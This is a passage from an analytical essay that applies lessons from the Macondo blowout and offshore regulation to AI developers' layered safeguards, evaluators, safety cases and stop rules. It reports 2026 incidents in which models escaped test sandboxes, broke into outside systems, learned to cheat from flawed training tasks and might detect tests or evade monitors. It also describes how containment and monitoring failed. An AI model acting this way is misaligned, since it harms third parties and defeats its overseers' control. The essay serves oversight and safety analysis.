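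The weakness is that the company writes the argument, and a regulator who lacks the time or skill to challenge it may adopt the company's assumptions. Britain partly guards against this by requiring an independent examination of each well's design and construction. The examiner may work for the same company if sufficiently separate from the managers responsible for the well. British regulators also recover much of their costs from the industry, but this does less harm than it would if operators could choose a more agreeable regulator.

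The North Sea near miss of December 2009 happened in British waters, on a rig with an accepted safety case. The crew were not alert despite it, and their one recovery is not evidence that the safety case saved them. A safety case accepted long before also could not easily have covered the changes BP made to its Macondo plan in the final week. Someone independent has to review such changes as they happen.

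The American SEMS rules borrowed some of this approach. Operators have to manage hazards systematically, but they don't have to persuade the regulator that their system is adequate before they start work.

### Putting the agencies back together

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. According to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*, existing regulations remain in force and the two bureaus keep their powers during a phased transition. The new agency's director has nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on steps to expand and modernise safety inspections.

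One agency will again lease the seabed and regulate the companies that drill it, though this doesn't fully restore MMS because revenue collection stays in a separate office, as Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* points out. Schuler notes that a recent law also requires the agency to hold 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades.

The department expects the merger to reduce duplication and improve coordination. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, told the Associated Press that two overlapping agencies can cause inconsistencies and delays. This is plausible, since inspectors who work alongside the leasing staff may learn more about a project. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called the plan a "handout to the oil industry". *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports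 that people who had investigated the regulators after the blowout also warned that the merger could harm safety oversight. Senior lawmakers raised similar concerns (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

The merger's effect on safety is hard to predict from Macondo. The clearest faults in the regulator's work there were missing rules and a shallow review, and a separate safety agency with the same rules might have approved the same plan. But a conflict of duties would do much of its damage before a permit is reviewed, by influencing which rules an agency writes and how many expert reviewers it hires, and that influence wouldn't be visible in a single permit.

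There are already some signs to watch. The agency's first acting director, Matthew Giacona, was also acting head of the leasing bureau. In August, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that he would leave for the company at the start of September. The move is the kind of tie between regulator and industry that the reforms were meant to loosen, though it doesn't show that he favoured Halliburton in office. The department had promised "no regulatory rollbacks" as part of the merger, according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*. In a separate action in August, it proposed to revise the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including those on real-time BOP monitoring, according to a Federal Register notice.

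### Whether the reforms reduced losses of well control

Blowout counts cannot yet show whether the reforms worked. The regulator's figures for 1992 to 2006 imply about one deepwater blowout every three years. If drilling continued at the same pace and the reforms halved the blowout rate, the chance of at most one blowout in the next ten years would be about 50 percent. If the reforms did nothing, the chance would still be about 15 percent, so a decade with at most one blowout would be only weak evidence that they had worked.

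A before-and-after comparison would have other problems. The rules changed in 2010, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2023, and the reported waivers make the text of the 2016 rule an unreliable guide to what operators were doing. Companies also had their own reasons to be careful after watching BP pay tens of billions of dollars. BP itself has apparently begun to require a call to shore about every negative pressure test. If losses of well control fell, it would be difficult to separate the effect of a new regulator from the effect of companies' own caution.

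Reports of BOP faults are more promising because faults are far more common than blowouts and the reports include cases in which another barrier held. Analysts could use them to see whether third-party verification finds defects that operators missed, and whether the two control pods still fail together more often than chance would explain. The reports would not show whether people have become better at reading pressure tests. For that, operators would have to report tests in which crews made and later corrected a misreading, including those in which the mistake did no harm.

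## Whether one AI developer's safeguards share a common cause

Companies that build the most capable AI models also rely on several imperfect protections. They use alignment training to try to make a model behave as intended. Before release, staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Once a model is in use, people and software monitor what it does. Containment keeps a model inside a closed computing environment, or sandbox, especially during risky tests. Access controls restrict who can use a model and for what, for example through filters that block requests for help with weapons.

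Testing and monitoring, like the checks at Macondo, reduce harm only if somebody acts on the results. Alignment training, containment and limits on access can prevent harm directly.

Developers use several safeguards because none is reliable enough alone. Dung and Mai note that users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and that standard training once failed to remove a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. They add that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe their safety work as layered defence. As with well barriers, the benefit of layering depends on whether the layers fail under different conditions.

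### Seven training techniques and the failures they share

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and asked which of them might fail under each of seven conditions:

- cost: developers are unwilling to accept the expense or the loss of performance, which the authors call a safety tax;
- capability: models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps;
- deception: early in training, models begin to pretend that they share their developers' goals;
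- collusion: several AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them;
- spillover: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general;
- judging: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | May fail because of |
|---|---|---|
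| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, deception, spillover, judging, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, spillover, judging, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, deception, collusion, spillover, judging, generalisation |
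| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spillover, judging, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a model on the combined work | Cost, generalisation |
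| Scientist AI | A proposed system would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |

(Dung and Mai's discussion is harsher than their own table on two of these. In it, they also write that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, and they count extreme capability as a problem for Scientist AI.)

If a developer combined human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, five conditions would still threaten all three. Adding representation engineering would reduce the five to two, deception and generalisation, and then adding debate would leave only generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining debate with current training methods, though they know of no leading model that has used debate.

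The paper bases its analysis on reasoning about each technique, not on experiments, and describes it as highly exploratory. It counts any condition that creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so a shared condition doesn't give the probability that techniques will fail together. It also deliberately selects conditions likely to affect many techniques and omits weaknesses peculiar to one, so a complete list would probably show less overlap.

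Dung and Mai compare only ways of training or designing a model. They set aside testing and monitoring, which they think could add more protection because those methods are so different. So their results can't show whether a developer's whole set of safeguards would fail together.

They do suggest one way competition could make the safeguards more alike. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in their table but cost the most, and private companies are unlikely to pay for them if doing so could put them behind competitors. Companies would then choose cheaper techniques that have most of their weaknesses in common, so their safeguards could become more likely to fail together even if staff applied each one carefully.

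### The Macondo argument applied to a developer

At Macondo, a small group at BP made most of the decisions that weakened the cement and the checks on it, while the well was late and over budget. A similar argument about an AI developer would run:

1. One management sets the time, staff and pass marks for every safeguard.
2. Competition pushes that management to move faster.
3. Moving faster weakens several safeguards at once.
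4. Those safeguards then fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest.

The first premise is the easiest to support. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a Safety Advisory Group assesses both what the models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then advises the company's leaders, according to OpenAI. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Leaders who can do that can also move people the other way. But most companies have a single management, so this premise only makes a common cause possible. (A developer's models also share training data and methods, which would correlate their failures under any management.)

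Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a similar argument from three other disasters: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They argue that competition has made people at AI companies who urge caution prove their case, when the people urging speed should have to. The same seems to have happened in BP's discussions of rig time. However, they support their claim about AI companies mostly with general works about AI races. They concede that they have no "smoking gun", partly because the full record of an organisation's decisions usually comes out only after a disaster. The developers' own publications since 2025 are more direct evidence.

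### What competition has changed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, dates from 2023. Under it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge.

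Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

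Nobody at BP stated so clearly that commercial pressure had changed a safety rule. But Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". A pledge to pause until Anthropic achieved that level of security could have meant pausing indefinitely.

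Barkett and colleagues propose that a company's policy revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. Anthropic gave both kinds of reasons for its February revision, so that revision fits both descriptions. In April the company tightened one part of the policy. According to Anthropic, the change lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. There have been too few revisions to show a direction.

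The February change removed a promise about what Anthropic would do if the safeguards were inadequate, but did not itself weaken any safeguard. The nearest equivalent on a rig would be a rule to stop work until a second barrier was in place. Losing such a rule affects all the barriers and matters most when they are already in doubt.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. A rival's release could therefore lead OpenAI to relax several safeguards at once, but the clause's existence doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed any.

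There is some evidence that faster development has also affected testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days for safety evaluations that had previously taken months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. This could be true, since software can run many tests in a day, so the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough the testing is.

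Other tests can't be hurried. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Rapid releases can therefore make a test less useful even if nobody shortens it.

### Safeguards missing at the same time

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, some of them got out of the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, during a test in which it had deliberately given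 a Claude model internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe weaknesses in several safeguards at once.

| Safeguard | OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | Anthropic, incidents disclosed on 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training had reinforced some kinds of cheating | Some flawed training tasks stayed in use |
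| Testing before release | The incident happened during a test | Audits had not warned of such severe misbehaviour |
| Monitoring | Monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records, afterwards |
| Containment | OpenAI had tested the environment, but it did not hold | A partner's environment was open to the internet |
| Limits on access | Filters against hacking were off on purpose | Filters against hacking were off on purpose |

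Both companies had a good reason to turn off the filters. They wanted to measure everything the models could do, and a filter would have hidden some of it. Their reason is comparable to the weak rock at Macondo, which justified some of BP's choices about the cement but not others.

The need for an accurate measurement doesn't explain the missing monitoring, because software can read a model's written reasoning and alert a person without changing the model's score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not extended them to these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This may slightly overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors and now knows what to look for.

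Because OpenAI treated research differently from products, the models in these tests lacked several safeguards that customers' versions had: safety instructions, filters and, in some products, a second model that reviewed risky actions. OpenAI later found that its customer software and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same kind of test.

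Anthropic had a similar gap. It began a company-wide effort to improve security in April 2026, but it says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

In a separate lapse, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover 133 million chats with contractors over about eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A gap that large suggests that Anthropic sometimes lost track of where its safeguards applied, but it is not evidence of haste.

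Some of the developers' safeguards were absent, as the upper cement plug was at Macondo. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) objects to calculating risk by multiplying the failure rates of separate components, partly because an accident can happen when every component works as intended. The filters fit that description because they were off by design.

### Warnings that did not stop the work

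OpenAI had several chances to stop before its models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In late May an internal team saw models in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking evaluations, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. After a server failed on 4 July, staff found that models had taken control of it. Staff made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models until 20 July.

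The leaders who handled the repairs did not know how significant the models' earlier messages were. Similarly, at Macondo, people who might have questioned the pressure readings heard only that the test had gone well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them. The advice of 27 June is the clearest case of a check that worked but did not lead anyone to stop.

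There is little independent evidence about the warnings in May and June, and the account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responded to the warnings.

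Anthropic took longer to notice its own problem. Its earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

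### Whether haste weakened the safeguards

The evidence of haste is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Much of a model's training consists of practice tasks scored by software. If a task has a flaw that lets the model score well by cheating, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing these tasks faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to examine every task that the automated checks flagged, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

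In the same period, Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the accident to several configuration errors, and in doing so found other faults in code that had grown messy over time.

These training problems come closest to a common cause in the strict sense. Flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat, which weakens alignment training. Training on a model's written reasoning could make that reasoning less honest, which would weaken the monitoring that depends on it. Both problems arose in a training system that Anthropic was expanding quickly. The company also concluded in April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

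The connection between the flawed tasks and the July incidents is less certain. Anthropic calls it a hypothesis and tested part of it by training a model on 80 real tasks with such flaws. In simulations, this model attacked other companies' systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before that training did not misbehave as much, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

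The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce this kind of behaviour. It doesn't show how much flawed tasks contributed in July, because the researchers picked only tasks with known flaws, while ordinary training mixes such tasks with many sound ones. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause.

Anthropic also doesn't say why it was making tasks so quickly. Competition is a plausible reason, and the company has said that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But that general policy statement doesn't show that a particular rival or deadline set the pace that spring.

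Haste at OpenAI is only an inference. The company resumed the tests two days after finding that models had taken over a server, which looks quick in hindsight, but staff who believed they had fixed the fault might have done the same with no deadline. In its account, OpenAI doesn't blame a deadline or a competitor. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that the company did not intend to release, so a launch date is not an obvious explanation.

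The evidence supports the early steps of the argument better than the later ones. Each company has a single management that can affect all its safeguards, and competition has influenced at least one company's rules. At Anthropic, rapid growth strained both security and the vetting of training tasks. But neither company's account shows that competition caused the gaps in monitoring or containment that preceded the incidents. Poor coverage of internal tests explains those gaps at least as well.

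### The same managements slowed down

A management that can weaken every safeguard can also strengthen them all, and both companies gave up time to do so.

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them, and fixed those before using them again. Its product teams paused work on most new features while engineers moved to security and related work. After the July incidents, it paused hacking tests by outside companies and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks.

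OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. It also paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to safety and security. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. OpenAI says this work was costly and delayed its most advanced research.

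Taking more care with every safeguard can greatly reduce joint failures. Suppose each of three safeguards failed as often as a barrier at the invented company, with probability 0.2 when the developer was in a hurry and 0.01 when it was careful. All three would then fail together with probability 0.008 under hurry and 0.000001 under care, so the joint risk would fall by a factor of 8,000. Improving only one safeguard by the same amount would reduce the joint risk by a factor of only 20.

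These pauses count against a simple version of the Macondo argument, in which competition always overrides safety. Anthropic slowed some of its work only months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company's written commitments are an imperfect guide to what it will do. Competitors can also make one another more cautious. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own incidents, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one.

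The timing of the pauses makes them less reassuring. Anthropic acted in February and April on problems its own staff had found, before any public incident. But OpenAI's main pause came after the intrusion, although its staff had seen signs of trouble in May. If managers slow down only when a check shows a problem, they may react too late when the checks are also weak.

A company-wide effort can also miss the same thing everywhere. Anthropic was overhauling both its training and its security in April, the month of its earliest incident, but neither project covered tests run by outside companies.

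### How a model differs from a well

A developer is in a better position than BP in some ways. Software is much easier to inspect and change than cement miles below a rig, which a crew can't watch set and can repair only slowly. Within about a month of disclosing its incidents, Anthropic had built a filter that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a person. It had also checked the records of recent internal tests. In the tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems, though it did find various configuration errors that models had used.

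An AI developer can repeat a test with one safeguard on and another off, as OpenAI did when it added its customers' instructions to the hacking evaluation. The developer can therefore measure how often two safeguards fail together. Nobody has been able to measure this for cement and the people who check it. Investigators could not rerun the evening of 20 April with a different crew or a cement log.

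However, quick repairs can create false confidence. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found by 6 July, but two days later the models were reaching the internet by a new route. Developers also run tests far more often than oil companies drill wells. Anthropic says hacking evaluations run many thousands of times. Even if all the safeguards failed together in only one run in 10,000, a developer that did 10,000 runs should expect about one such failure.

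There is less agreement about what counts as adequate protection for an AI model than for an oil well. At Macondo, engineers could calculate what the pressure gauges should have shown if the well was sealed. Barkett and colleagues point out that an AI system's important properties are harder to measure, and that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning. People under pressure to move on may find an unclear result easier to explain away. But Barkett and colleagues also note that AI developers have thought much more about such risks than NASA or Boeing had at a comparable stage.

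The most important difference is that a model may respond to its safeguards. It may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas the pressure in a reservoir doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing the cement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment training fails on one model in 100, and that a test before release normally misses one such failure in ten. A dangerous model would pass in one case in 1,000. If half of the badly trained models behaved well whenever they detected a test, the test would miss 55 percent of the failures, and a dangerous model would pass about once in 180 cases. The test would be much weaker on the models most important to catch, even if the developer had taken all the time it wanted.

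Monitoring can have the same problem. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor detects misbehaviour, the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave. To reduce this risk, Anthropic changed the monitor it had added to its training environments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expects to be able to show that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee this because future models may be better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

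## What would make an AI developer's safeguards less dependent on one another

After the incidents of July 2026, AI developers and governments proposed or adopted new checks, most of which let somebody outside the developer's management examine its safeguards. An outsider may not share the staff's beliefs and has no launch date to meet, so these checks can correct a shared belief or reduce the effect of a common cause. They do much less about a shared part or a cascade, which the developer has to address by changing the system itself.

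| Check | Dependence it could reduce | Who pays | What the checker sees | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Shared belief, common cause | Apparently METR | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff see | No such power announced |
| Four evaluators inside OpenAI | Shared belief, common cause | Varies | Selected models and records | No such power announced |
| Safety cases at OpenAI | Shared belief | OpenAI | The company's own evidence | Yes |
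| Auditor and board committee under the White House accord | Common cause | Unsettled | Largely what the company allows | Only through the board |
| European Commission | Common cause | The public | Documents and models, on request | It can halt sales in the EU |

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often had limited access, information and time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss faults in a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every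 use of a model.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. By 15 October a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work under this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information in METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

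OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and may request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

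Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. He seems to be right about the commitment, judging by the published terms.

An evaluator who works among the staff can question what they all take for granted. Colleagues who already accept a conclusion have little reason to recheck the steps that led to it. METR (2026) did some of this in March, before it had a team inside Anthropic, when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also recommended a closer look at whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

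Evaluators need staff to speak freely if they are to find such weaknesses. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make the evaluators' interviews less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

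Evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't depend on any one developer's fee. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

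Goodfire's independence is also doubtful, but for a different reason. It will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This may well improve the safeguards, but it makes Goodfire more like an extra engineering team than an outside check.

None of these evaluators has said publicly that it can halt a training run. They can warn the company, its board or the public, but someone else has to act on the warning.

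### Safety cases before training runs

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that AI training have something similar to Britain's offshore safety case. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

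*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes several measures against shared belief in OpenAI's guidelines. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the case and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the argument.

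The dissent report is a good idea, and it would probably work better if its author estimated the risk before reading the training team's argument. The vetoes could also give less protection than the same number of independent vetoes would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three reviewers misses a flawed case half the time. All three would miss one flawed case in eight if they judged independently, but closer to one in two if they all relied on the same assurance from the monitoring team.

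All the reviewers also work for OpenAI, so commercial pressure could affect every one of them. The guidelines are meant to counter this by making the leader of each run directly responsible for its safety case and counting safety in performance reviews. Barkett and colleagues go further, recommending that safety staff report through a structure separate from release deadlines and be able to delay a release without being overruled by the managers under pressure.

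OpenAI moved quickly from proposal to practice, and by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought following them fully would be a very large improvement.

### The White House accord and the laws

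On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A board committee can overrule the managers who set deadlines, so it might reduce deadline pressure, which can weaken several safeguards at once and which an auditor can only report. However, directors depend on those managers for much of their information and have their own reasons to want the company to succeed.

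The accord is voluntary, and President Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". It has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its four evaluators partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. But a company that can choose its auditor, set the auditor's access and leave the arrangement can do so when it is under the most pressure.

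A law can prevent a developer from cancelling an audit because a release is late. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Yearly audits would still miss a lot. Less than two months passed between the first signs of trouble that OpenAI's staff saw in May and the Hugging Face intrusion in July, so the whole episode could fit between two audits.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. A register would make it easier to exclude an auditor with a record of poor work. Designating several certifiers could recreate a problem in offshore drilling, where operators hire and pay the firms that verify their equipment. If developers could choose among certifiers, the state would need to monitor whether they were choosing the most lenient.

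Of the checkers, the European Commission depends least on the developers' goodwill. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The threat of losing that market would be strong for a company with a product to sell. But the gaps in OpenAI's safeguards were in a hacking test of an unreleased model in California, and the threat is a less direct way to stop such a test. Charnock and colleagues also note that the EU's code of practice for these models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without defining the word.

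### When several developers share a checker

Meta and Google both had incidents in 2026 during tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. Sharing a contractor can give companies with separate managements and models a common cause of failure, because one badly configured environment, or one mistaken assumption about who is watching the network, could affect tests at all of the contractor's clients. The overlap doesn't show that Irregular was at fault in either case. A contractor that runs tests for several developers will be involved in several developers' incidents even if its work is better than average.

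The same could happen with evaluators. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if its methods missed a kind of deception at one company, they would probably miss it at the other. OpenAI uses four organisations, but they have different jobs, which limits how much they can check one another. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review its alignment tests, and Apollo will look for signs that models are working against their developers. Their work overlaps in places, but OpenAI would get an independent second opinion only if two of them examined the same run without seeing each other's conclusions.

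Common standards have a similar drawback. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross an agreed level of capability. OpenAI argues that companies could then take precautions without falling behind less careful rivals. Such standards would address competitive pressure directly, which no evaluator can do, but the proposal does not say who would enforce them.

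But a flawed standard would let every developer make the same mistake. OpenAI suggests basing the levels mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold, though OpenAI also proposes using other tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. It will also have to choose between comparable tests and varied ones.

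### Rules for stopping, set in advance

BP's engineers never wrote down what would count as a failed pressure test. A rule set in advance helps when a team shares a mistaken belief, because nobody has to be persuaded that a reading is bad. It also makes it harder for managers to give in to commercial pressure, since they would have to break the rule openly to continue after a failed test.

Rules for when to stop were already common in AI developers' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a release in nine of 12 companies' policies and conditions for halting development in eight. One of the eight was Anthropic's, but the company dropped its pledge to pause two months later. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a stop rule in the framework has some legal force,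 though the developer still writes the rule.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This would catch an alert that everyone overlooks, but it probably wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to a security alert and advised that the evaluation could continue. To catch that kind of mistake, the rule would have to stop the run as soon as an alert came in and let it restart only after someone outside the team had explained the alert.

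OpenAI's pause in September shows what a condition for restarting might look like. The company paused training of its most capable models after one of its models used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot during training. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The cutoff was a specific change to the containment that had failed, which is better than a general assurance that staff would be more careful. But OpenAI appears to have chosen the condition after the incident.

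A stop rule also needs equipment that works. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can halt any research job. Before a model produces output, the software running it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Output ends within 35 seconds after a monitor or a person triggers a stop. OpenAI put the control in a central service because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs, and any of them could accidentally disable a safeguard built into that code.

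This makes Control Room a shared part, much as the blind shear ram was at Macondo. OpenAI has dealt with the most obvious failure, because Control Room refuses all requests if it goes down, which stops the models. The blowout preventer, by contrast, stayed open unless something closed it. The remaining dangers are that Control Room keeps running but grants permission when it shouldn't, or that a model runs without its permission. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

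### Reviewing late changes together

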